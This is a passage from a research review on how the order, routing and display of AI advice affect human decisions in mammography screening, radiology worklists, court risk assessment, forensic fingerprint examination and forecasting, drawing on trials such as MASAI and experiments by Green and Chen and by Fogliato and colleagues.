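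*The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on how the order of search results affects fingerprint examiners. When police search a database for a fingerprint from a crime scene, the computer returns a ranked list of similar prints, and an examiner compares each with the original. The researchers gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 candidates, and the researchers varied where the true match appeared. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to pick a wrong print near the top of the list, sometimes when the true match was further down.

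In ordinary casework, a high rank is evidence of a match because the computer ranks prints by similarity. But the examiner then judges much the same similarity by eye, and can easily count the same evidence twice. Some forensic laboratories use sequential procedures to control what examiners see first. A laboratory could also shuffle the list and hide the ranks, but it would lose some of the time saved by starting with the most likely candidate.

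The harm from a wrong early judgment depends on what the AI does with the case. If it *removes* the case, nobody looks at it, so nobody can correct the mistake. If it *routes* some cases to two readers and others to one, at least one person could still notice the mistake. If it *reorders* cases, the usual number of readers see each one and only the timing changes, but the delay may harm a patient with a brain haemorrhage.

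### How MASAI sorted mammograms

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it and what they saw.

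The table shows the procedure, with results for roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group from Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

| Risk score | Radiologists | AI information shown | Mammograms | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Score | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | Score, then marks | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
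| 10 | Two | Score, then marks | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The procedure combined two orders in a single reading. Radiologists could see the score in the worklist and beside the images from the start, as in AI-first order. The marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the case, as in second-reader mode.

Mammograms in the top 1% or so also carried a flag, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists still used their own judgment, and in the early results they recalled 189 of the 490 women with this flag. Of those recalled, 136 had cancer, which was more than half of all the cancers found in the AI group.

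### Cancers found, workload and interval cancers

Over the whole trial, radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The rate was 29% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group, but with only seven more false alarms. They also did 44% fewer readings in that group, 61,248 compared with 109,692.

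The extra cancers were 53 invasive cancers and 23 carcinomas in situ. None of the extra ductal carcinomas in situ were of the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous.

The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a reduction of 12%. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the AI procedure narrowly passed. Halving the readings probably did little harm by this measure, but the trial doesn't establish that the AI prevented interval cancers.

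Gommers and colleagues also found higher sensitivity in the AI group (80.5% compared with 73.8%), counting interval cancers as misses, with the same specificity of 98.5%. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so screening detected 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer emerged later. Random assignment should have produced groups with similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra cancers detected probably would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives or lead to treatment that some women never needed, but it raises the measured sensitivity in either case.

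The benefit may have grown during the trial. Subtracting the early counts from the final ones leaves 94 cancers among about 13,000 women in the AI group and 59 among a similar number of controls, a much larger gap than the 20% in the first report. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more. Chance could also explain the change, as could cancers from the early period that entered the records late. Growing trust is also a risk if the AI later makes a mistake, and Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could increase with time.

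### Routing and display arrived together

The AI group differed from the control group in at least four ways: most mammograms had one reader instead of two, and radiologists saw a risk score, could turn on marks, and were instructed to recall the riskiest cases. The trial measured the combined effect of these changes, so it can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of what the radiologists saw.

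Routing alone is unlikely to explain the extra cancers detected. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading, so removing the second reader should, if anything, lower detection. The score, the marks and the instruction are more likely explanations. Radiologists might also have been less tired and read more carefully.

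Lång and colleagues hoped that radiologists who saw the score and knew how common cancer was in each group would be less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk mammograms and to miss cancers on high-risk ones. In Stockholm, where radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, detection rose by only 4% when the AI replaced one of them. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference in workflow could partly explain MASAI's larger gain, but the two programmes also used different software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools these two trials with a Korean one but advises against using the pooled result because the trials addressed different questions.

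Separating the effects would take a trial with four groups: routing or universal double reading, each with scores visible or hidden. Hiding the score would be difficult with routing. MASAI used separate worklists for single and double reading, so a case's worklist showed whether the AI had rated it as high-risk. Even in one mixed list, a second radiologist who saw a colleague's assessment would know that the AI had rated the case as high-risk.

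Transpara 1.7.0 is now several years old. The researchers plan to store the trial's mammograms so that others can run newer algorithms on them. That would show whether a newer system sorts the cases better, but not how radiologists would have responded to its scores.

### When cancers become rarer or more common in the worklist

Sorting also changes how often a reader encounters a cancer, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the *prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

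Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

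It is partly reasonable for readers to call fewer mammograms abnormal when few women have cancer, since a faint shadow is then more likely to be harmless. Readers may be demanding more evidence rather than getting worse at telling abnormal images from normal ones. Gur and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, varied the share of abnormal chest X-rays between 2% and 28% and found no significant change in the area under the ROC curve. If readers demand less evidence at high prevalence, they will raise more false alarms as well as find more cancers. Haste also contributes, at least in the laboratory, where Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that much of the effect disappeared when people could correct an answer they had just given.

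Removing easy negatives makes cancer more common among the cases that remain. If *p* is the share of cases with cancer, and the AI removes a share *r* of all cases and a share *m* of the cancers, then

new share with cancer = p × (1 − m) / (1 − r).

In the table above, 244 of 39,690 mammograms led to a cancer diagnosis, or 1 in 163. If the AI had removed every mammogram with a score of 1–7, it would have taken out 77% of the mammograms and 2.5% of the detected cancers, leaving 238 cancers among 9,226 mammograms, or 1 in 39. Cancer would have been about four times as common among the mammograms radiologists read.

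Removal could then increase the number of cancers found, even though some would never reach a radiologist. If these 244 were all the cancers, and radiologists missed 30% of them in the full worklist, they would find 171. After the removal, they would find the same number out of 238 if they missed about 28%, so an improvement of less than two percentage points would make up for the loss. Nobody has shown that raising the share of cases with cancer from 1 in 163 to 1 in 39 has this effect. The remaining cases would also be harder on average, and reading only those all day might be more tiring.

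Routing has the opposite effect on the low-risk list. In MASAI, the mammograms with a single reader had a cancer rate of about 1 per 1,000, a sixth of the overall rate. So if the AI scores a cancer too low, the only person who reads that mammogram has good reason to expect a normal result and can also see the score. That reader is less likely to catch the AI's mistakes than an independent one. Reordering can create the same problem within a working day if the radiologist reads most of the suspicious cases in the morning and ends with a long run of normal ones.

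### Moving urgent cases up the queue

Reordering has greatly reduced waiting times, mostly in studies other than randomised trials. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* and *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* describe studies by Annarumma, Baltruschat, Nam and their colleagues, in which software moved abnormal chest X-rays forward. For brain haemorrhage, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites Arbabshirani and colleagues (2018), whose system upgraded routine head scans to urgent when it detected signs of bleeding. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), reports the one large randomised trial.

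| Study | Cases | Time to report or diagnosis, usual order | With AI reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annarumma and colleagues, simulation | Critical chest X-rays | 11.2 days | 2.7 days |
| Baltruschat and colleagues, simulation | Critical chest X-rays | 80 minutes | 35–50 minutes |
| Nam and colleagues | Critical chest X-rays | 56 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Arbabshirani and colleagues | Routine head scans with haemorrhage | 512 minutes | 19 minutes |
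| Woznitza and colleagues, randomised | Chest X-rays from primary care | 47 hours | 34 hours |

Woznitza and colleagues' trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays in England. Radiologists had the AI in both groups, and only the reordering was switched on or off at random each day, so the trial isolates the effect of reordering much better than MASAI isolates the effect of routing. Faster reports did not lead to faster care. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. Among the 558 people with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with reordering and 46 days without, a difference that could be due to chance. University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that referral rates, treatment start times and cancer stage were also similar.

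The 13 hours saved on the report were about 1% of the time to diagnosis, and patients then joined the same queues for scans and appointments. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI reordering for these X-rays. Their result is weak evidence about brain haemorrhage cases, where a doctor may act on the report within minutes.

Reordering cases doesn't let radiologists read more of them, so moving one case up pushes others back. Suppose 100 X-rays are waiting, each takes three minutes to read, and the AI flags 10 scattered through the queue. If a radiologist reads them in order of arrival, a flagged X-ray waits about two and a half hours on average for its report. Reading the flagged ones first cuts that to about 17 minutes, but the other 90 wait an average of 15 minutes longer.

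A delay of a quarter of an hour matters little if the other 90 X-rays are normal, but an abnormal X-ray that the AI missed is among them. In a busy department, newly flagged cases can keep moving ahead of it. Baltruschat and colleagues (2021) saw this in a simulation reported in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. The average time to report a collapsed lung fell from 80 to 36 minutes, but the longest rose from 890 to 1,293 minutes. Limiting how long any case could wait reduced the longest time to 979 minutes. Averages and medians hide these long waits, so a department that reorders its worklist should also track the longest waits for cases the AI did not flag.

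### Rajpurkar and Topol's case for separate roles

If people use AI advice badly, one option is to stop giving it to them and divide the work instead. Pranav Rajpurkar, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed this in a 2025 editorial, *Beyond Assistance*. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, they describe three models:

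- In the *AI-first sequential model*, the AI prepares material such as a summary of the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- In the *doctor-first sequential model*, the radiologist interprets the image, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- In the *case allocation model*, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

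The first two names are easy to confuse with AI-first and human-first order. In both models, though, the radiologist makes the diagnosis, so there may be no second judgment to anchor on or discount. A summary can still influence the radiologist by what it leaves out. Case allocation is a form of pre-screening. Rajpurkar and Topol favour this model, according to Carey in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. In one version, the AI rules out normal cases.

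The argument rests on the disappointing record of AI assistance. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk in which Rajpurkar described a randomised study of 227 radiologists. The AI alone outperformed 78% of them by area under the ROC curve, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Agarwal and colleagues likewise concluded that it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both, but Rajpurkar co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent support. He also co-founded a radiology AI company, as Radiology Business notes in *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor' between AI, radiologists*.

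In the same talk, Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing AI advice only when they are unsure. Clinicians have to look at a case to know whether they are unsure, so by the time they see advice they have in effect judged first, though they may not have recorded an answer.

A Dutch study, described in an RSNA press release, applied a similar rule to past mammograms. The AI alone decided the 38% for which its certainty was high enough, including some recalls, and two radiologists read the rest. This strategy found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, similar to having two radiologists read every mammogram. Because the study was retrospective, it couldn't test how radiologists would behave if they no longer saw the cases the AI had decided.

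### Checking the cases nobody reads

The main objection to removing cases is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. An older study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, which *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* reviews, estimated that removing the 17% of mammograms with the lowest scores would also remove 1% of those with cancer. A human reader might have caught some of these cancers, but without one they surface only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

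A high success rate among the cases an AI removes is weak evidence that the filter is safe. In MASAI's early results, so few women had cancer that a system clearing mammograms at random would have been right more than 99% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* makes a related point about prevalence and advises against using a negative AI result alone to exclude a significant finding. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) argues that MASAI and a UK trial of AI as second reader support reducing human reading but not autonomous reporting, because a radiologist remained accountable throughout both trials.

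However, the human check takes a lot of radiologists' time. In MASAI, radiologists read about 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1–7 for each cancer they found among them. Lång and colleagues assume a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, which works out to about 100 hours per cancer. A service short of radiologists might find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere.

Radiologists also use information that the AI doesn't have. About a quarter of the recalls among MASAI's single-read mammograms followed symptoms the women reported, such as a lump. A system that removes cases based on the image alone would need another way to get these women's cases to a radiologist.

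Random audits would restore part of the check. A hospital could send 5% of the removed mammograms to a radiologist, unmarked and mixed into the normal worklist. If they were marked, the radiologist would know that the AI had cleared them and would expect to find nothing, which would weaken the audit.

Audits of this size can detect a serious failure but not a modest one. Five per cent of 30,464 mammograms is 1,523, and at a rate of 0.2 cancers per 1,000, the radiologist would most likely find none. Finding none would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 2 per 1,000, ten times higher. The audit could still reveal a badly set threshold at a new site, a realistic danger, since the UK researchers had to reset theirs when they moved to new data. Detecting a doubling of the rate would take tens of thousands of audited cases. A hospital can learn more from the same effort by auditing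 more of the cases just below the removal threshold, where missed cancers are more likely, while still randomly checking some of the lowest scores. It would also need to follow up interval cancers among the removed cases, because some cancers aren't visible to the radiologist doing the audit.

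## Risk assessment in courts and evidence comparison in forensic laboratories

Accuracy is harder to measure in courts than in clinics. A screening programme can eventually count the cancers it missed, but a court that jails a defendant before trial never learns what that person would have done if released. Most experiments on the order of judgment have asked members of the public to predict the behaviour of defendants whom courts released.

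### What the judge sees, and when

A *risk assessment* is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to break the terms of release, or an offender to be arrested again. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen built a tool to resemble those in US courts. It calculates a percentage from five facts: age, type of offence, past arrests, past convictions and any earlier failure to appear in court. Such tools are modest predictors, and theirs had an area under the ROC curve of 0.66.

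Judges normally receive the risk score or category along with the rest of the case file, which amounts to concurrent display. According to Green and Chen, some places treat the tool's answer as the default and require judges to justify any departure from it. These justifications show when a judge disagrees with the score, but not what the judge thought before seeing it.

The score can also affect a case before the judge considers it. In New Jersey it helps determine whether police issue a summons or seek a warrant, and in Pennsylvania it determines whether the court orders a report on the offender's background. A Pennsylvania judge who receives such a report can therefore guess something about the score, much as a radiologist can guess something about an AI's score from the worklist.

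### Predicting before seeing the score

Green and Chen ran their experiment in March 2019 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read 40 short profiles and estimated each person's risk in steps of 10 percentage points. One group of 1,156 judged defendants awaiting trial, and another of 732 judged loan applicants. Some saw the tool's estimate beside the profile, while others predicted first, then saw the estimate and predicted again.

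The score for each prediction was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the person broke the terms or defaulted and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% scores 0.51 if the person breaks the terms or defaults, and 0.91 otherwise.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Concurrent display | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Human-first order, provisional judgment | 0.772 | 0.799 |
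| Human-first order, final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Human-first order did better than every other arrangement that involved people, but worse than the tool alone. Its advantage over concurrent display was statistically significant in both settings (p = 0.041 and 0.019) but tiny. The reported effect sizes suggest that the test treated all predictions as independent, even though each person made 40, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

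The third row, the most informative, shows that people in the human-first order already did much better than people without the tool before they saw its estimate for the case. About 70% of their improvement on defendants, and 75% on loans, was present in their provisional judgments. Green and Chen conclude that the tool had trained them. With loans, most of the training seems to have happened quickly, because provisional judgments improved sharply after a single case.

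Seeing a few of the tool's estimates may simply have taught participants roughly how common violations are, which is useful but different from learning to tell risky defendants from safe ones. In the sample, 32% of defendants broke the terms of release. Someone who answered "30%" for every defendant, without reading any profiles, would have scored 0.781, practically the same as people in human-first order. On loans, the same strategy would have scored 0.806, higher than people scored with concurrent display.

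Green and Chen found that, in either order, participants couldn't judge how accurate the tool was and didn't rely on it more when it was right. In the human-first order, participants who thought more highly of the tool had seen it do worse.

Human-first order did seem to reduce one racial disparity. When the tool rated a defendant as riskier than people working alone did, participants with concurrent display moved halfway towards the tool's rating if the defendant was black (a weight of 0.50) but barely moved if the defendant was white (0.12). In human-first order, the gap between the two weights fell from 0.38 to 0.07. But these gaps aren't directly comparable, because the weight in human-first order is measured from each person's own first prediction and so leaves out any bias already in it. It is fairer to compare how far final answers strayed from the tool. Participants' deviations were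 2.3 percentage points harsher towards black defendants than white ones with concurrent display, and 0.6 points harsher in human-first order. This also suggests a reduction, but the disparity did not appear at all in a later experiment.

### A second experiment, with no advantage

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) reports that later experiment. (Fogliato also led the study of veterinary radiologists.) In it, 531 Mechanical Turk participants judged people sentenced in Pennsylvania. For each offender, they gave a probability of re-arrest within three years and a yes-or-no prediction. They judged the first 14 cases without the tool and learned the outcome after each one. On the next 25 cases, 260 participants saw the tool's estimate with the profile, and the rest predicted before seeing it.

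| | Concurrent display | Human-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no predictions that were right | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Yes-or-no predictions that differed from the tool's | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Average distance from the tool's probability, first answer | – | 18.8 points |
| Average distance from the tool's probability, final answer | 16.1 points | 13.3 points |

People who committed to a number first ended up closer to the tool than the concurrent group did, although anchoring should have had the opposite effect. The commit-first group's average weight of advice was 0.37, the same as Bailey and colleagues' figure for human advisers of unknown quality. Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. People who have already given their own answer may feel that they have shown some independence and can now defer, while the concurrent group may avoid copying the tool so as to look diligent. Or people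 who predict first may notice how often the tool roughly agrees with them and trust it more, but both groups reported similar trust, which counts against this explanation.

The accuracy figures are a weak test of whether order matters, because neither group performed well. Only 42% of the offenders were arrested again, so a participant who answered "no" every time would have been right 58% of the time. The median assessment took 10 seconds. The tool was right about 66% of the time, so its advice could have improved participants' accuracy considerably, but both groups missed most of that gain.

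### Why the two results differ

The results of the two experiments are closer than their conclusions suggest. Green and Chen found a difference of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reported it as significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Fogliato and colleagues had chosen a threshold of 0.001 in advance, which neither of Green and Chen's results would have met. Fogliato and colleagues also based their main comparison on yes-or-no answers, which can hide small improvements in probability estimates. Participants often predicted re-arrest even when they had put its likelihood well below 50%, so improving their estimates didn't reliably improve their yes-or-no predictions.

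Training may explain the rest. If Green and Chen's participants gained mainly by learning from the tool how common violations are, Fogliato and colleagues' participants had less to gain, because they had already seen 14 outcomes. No experiment has tested this directly, but researchers could easily do so by telling all participants the base rate at the start and checking whether human-first order still has an advantage.

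Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the Pennsylvania data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and dispute the finding of no difference. They split a person's shortfall into the loss from following the tool too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it on the wrong cases. People in the human-first order lost less from the first and slightly more from the second. Part of this result arises because the concurrent group was measured against a slightly higher baseline, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Committing first brought people's overall reliance closer to the right level but didn't help them see when the tool was wrong.

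Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, compared lay predictions with those of COMPAS, a commercial recidivism score, and built models that combined the two. People and COMPAS differed, but not in ways that could significantly improve the prediction. If even an ideal formula for combining them gains little from a lay person's judgment, having the person form that judgment before seeing the score can't help much either. This reasoning doesn't carry over to judges, who hear arguments and see people, because the profiles in these experiments left out that information.

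### Experiments that used only one order

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) are often cited in this debate, but they didn't compare judging before seeing the machine's prediction with judging after. As Fogliato and colleagues describe the experiment, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, then saw the machine's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer. When they changed it, the new answer matched the machine's in nearly half of cases. The order in which defendants appeared made no difference to how much people relied on the machine.

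Portela and colleagues' study of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison system's risk tool, has the same limitation, but its participants are more valuable because they include professionals who use the tool at work. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes RisCanvi evaluations as a routine part of prison life in Catalonia. The researchers tested a machine-learning version with these professionals, with students and practitioners in relevant fields, and with online participants. Participants predicted whether a released prisoner would return to prison, then revised the prediction with the tool's help. Revised predictions were more accurate in every group, and the professionals did better than the online participants. So experience didn't stop people from using advice that arrived second, although we can't tell whether they would have used it better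 if they had seen it first.

### What judges do with a score

Judges in the field seem more inclined to ignore risk scores than to anchor on them. Green and Chen cite research from Kentucky and Virginia, where judges often overrode the tool when it recommended release and relied on it less as time went on. That is advice discounting under what is normally concurrent display, and a rule that made judges commit first might add to it. (Or it might not, if judges behave like the participants in the Pennsylvania experiment.)

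The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues compared cases where the judge received the score with cases where the judge didn't. In their preliminary data, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

The trial varied whether the judge saw the score but not when, so it can't show which order is better. If showing the score barely changed decisions on average, though, having the judge decide first could remove little anchoring on average in that court. The average could still hide opposite effects if the score made the judge harsher to some defendants and more lenient to others. A judge who sees the score in some cases may also apply what they learn from it to the others, as Green and Chen's participants did,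 which would make the score look less influential than it is.

Even a large effect on judges' predictions might not change the sentences they give. Among Pennsylvania drug offenders, courts jailed 68% of those charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanours, although the two groups had almost the same rate of re-arrest (47% and 45%). Judges were following state guidelines to weigh the seriousness of the crime. A court that wanted a provisional judgment would therefore do better to ask for the judge's estimate of risk than for a provisional sentence. The estimate can be compared with the score, and a judge who revises it doesn't have to retract a decision about someone's liberty.

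*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer kind of court tool, a language-model assistant that checks whether debt-collection claims meet legal requirements and quotes the passages it relies on. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. The experiment did not test whether reviewers should make their own judgment before seeing the assistant's answer. Anchoring ought to matter less here than in risk assessment, because a reviewer can check a quoted date in seconds but cannot check a 40% risk of re-arrest. The remaining danger is that a reviewer won't notice a missing document if the assistant doesn't mention it.

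### Outcomes that nobody observes

All of these accuracy figures depend on knowing what happened. Green and Chen started with records of 151,461 felony defendants but could use only those whom courts had released before trial, because nobody knows whether the others would have returned to court. A defendant with a bad record who was released anyway may have had something in their favour that the judge noticed but that isn't in the file. Restricting the sample this way leaves out the people judges thought too dangerous to release, and with them much of the evidence on whether judges have information that the tool lacks.

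Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 490 of them keep to the terms. If we count detention as a prediction that the defendant would break the terms, the judge was right about 490 people and wrong about 210, and we don't know about the 300 who were detained. The judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 49%, if none of the 300 would have broken the terms, to 79%, if all of them would have. If changing the order of human and AI judgment improved accuracy by two or three points, we couldn't detect the improvement within that range.

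The usual shortcut is to look at violations among released defendants, and it can mislead. Imagine a trial that randomly assigns 1,000 similar defendants to each order:

| | Concurrent display | Human-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 600 |
| Broke the terms | 210 | 150 |
| Share of those released | 30% | 25% |

The lower rate in the trial came from detaining 100 more people, which prevented 60 violations. Detaining 100 people at random from the original 700 would have prevented about 30, so the judges chose with some skill, but they also jailed 40 people who would not have committed a violation. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs a violation against a needless detention, which an accuracy score cannot determine.

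Random assignment makes this comparison possible because the two groups start out alike. Without it, a court that changed when judges saw the AI's risk assessment and then had fewer violations couldn't tell whether its judges were deciding better or just more strictly. Researchers also need to count outcomes for everyone in both groups, not only for those released.

The Pennsylvania data largely avoid the problem, because the three-year period started when an offender left prison or began supervision in the community. But as in every study here, the outcome is an arrest. If police watch some groups more closely than others, even a perfect predictor of arrests will be biased when used to predict crime.

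### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic science has gone further than the courts in writing rules for what an expert may see first. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose print had come up in a database search. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards. After they saw Mayfield's clear print, they began to find its features in the blurred one from Madrid.

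*Linear sequential unmasking* is meant to prevent this. Krane and colleagues proposed an early version for DNA in 2008, and Dror and colleagues set out the general procedure in 2015. For a fingerprint it goes roughly as follows:

1. A case manager holds back the suspect's print, along with anything irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession.
2. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, marks its features, and records how confident they are in each one.
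3. The examiner receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. The examiner may revise the original marks only within limits. Every change goes on record, and features marked with high confidence are the hardest to change.
5. The examiner reports a conclusion, and the file shows which features came before the comparison and which came after.

Most AI workflows lack the fourth step. Experiments in which people answer before seeing the AI's answer usually let them revise anything for any reason. Here, the strength of the first observation limits how much the examiner can revise, and a reviewer can see how much of a match rests on features that the examiner noticed only after knowing where to look.

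Ulery and colleagues (2015) measured how common such changes are. They had 170 fingerprint examiners mark prints before and during comparison. Examiners had added or deleted features in about 90% of the matches they declared. In the study's one false match, the examiner had added nearly all of the matching features during the comparison. This looks a lot like the Mayfield case, though one error can't establish a pattern.

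The same study supports the main objection to strict limits. Among comparisons that didn't end in a match, examiners added features more often when the two prints came from the same finger. Some of the additions were therefore probably real details that the examiner had overlooked, and forbidding them would make examiners miss correct matches. The procedure restricts changes instead of banning them because of this trade-off between anchoring and discounting. Ulery and colleagues documented the problem but didn't compare laboratories with and without the procedure, so we can't tell from their results how many errors it prevents.

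Another objection is that somebody other than the examiner has to control the information, which is hard in a laboratory with two employees. An examiner may also need some background, such as the fact that a print came from a curved bottle. The procedure can't protect the first step if a detective has already described the suspect over the phone.

A fingerprint examiner can't reach a conclusion without the suspect's print, whereas a judge can estimate risk without a score. The examiner's procedure therefore offers no guidance on how much weight an AI's opinion deserves, but it does suggest a better thing to record before seeing that opinion. Examiners first list the features they see, without a verdict, so they don't have to retract a "match" or "no match" after seeing the suspect's print. Radiologists could likewise note "faint shadow, left lung, fairly sure" before seeing the AI's output,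 and decide between "nodule" and "no nodule" afterwards. This would record their independent observations without committing them to an answer, though measuring how much they rely on the AI would still require a provisional judgment.

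## Forecasting and content review

Forecasts are easier to score than bail decisions because everyone eventually learns whether the event happened, whatever the forecaster predicted. Forecasters have also long written down private estimates before hearing anyone else's. *Content review* means judging text or images, for example whether a claim is true or a post breaks a platform's rules. Developers often also use reviewers' answers as the standard for testing an AI, which gives human-first order a purpose it doesn't have in other settings.

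### Private estimates before discussion

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, and an organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually with some of the reasons behind them. The experts then answer again, sometimes over several rounds. Nobody knows who gave which estimate, so a senior expert has no more influence than a junior one.

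A newer procedure, known by its steps as "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", lets people talk to each other:

1. Each person studies the question alone and records a private estimate.
2. The group sees all the estimates and discusses why they differ.
3. Each person privately records a second estimate.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

Both procedures use the human-first order, but participants see other people's answers instead of an AI's. An organiser can add an AI by revealing its forecast at the second step, so the first estimates record what the group thought without it.

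*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) gives a reason to keep those first estimates. The researchers asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times and earned money for close answers. Between rounds, participants saw the group's average on some questions, everybody's estimates on others, and nothing on the rest.

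When people saw what others thought, their estimates converged, but the group's combined answer did not become significantly more accurate. An identity that Lorenz and colleagues cite explains how this can happen even if every individual improves:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates.

Suppose the true value is 50 and two people estimate 40 and 80. Their squared errors average 500, the variance is 400, and the squared error of their average is 100. After comparing estimates, they move to 55 and 65. Their squared errors now average 125, but the variance has fallen to 25, so the squared error of their average is still 100. Both people are closer to the truth, but the organiser's average is no more accurate. The organiser is also worse off because the range of estimates no longer contains the true value. Lorenz and colleagues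 found this narrowing too, and participants also became more confident as they converged.

The experiment tested a weak form of exchange, though. Participants saw numbers without reasons, and the average was often misleading because a few enormous guesses inflated it. Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but first estimates averaged 2,644, with a median of 130. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a simulation to argue that whether social influence helps a group depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start.

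People may also adjust a private estimate before seeing any other answers. First estimates seemed to vary less when participants knew the group would see them, and Lorenz and colleagues suggest people felt uneasy about standing out. A forecaster who expects to be compared with an AI might likewise choose a safer number.

### When the software forecasts first

Companies usually forecast sales in the opposite order, starting with software. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, studied three manufacturers and a retailer. Software first predicted each product's sales from its past sales. Staff then met to consider this figure alongside news such as planned promotions and agree on a final forecast. This is close to AI-first order, with simple statistical software in place of an AI.

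The later journal article, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), covers more than 60,000 forecasts. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones.

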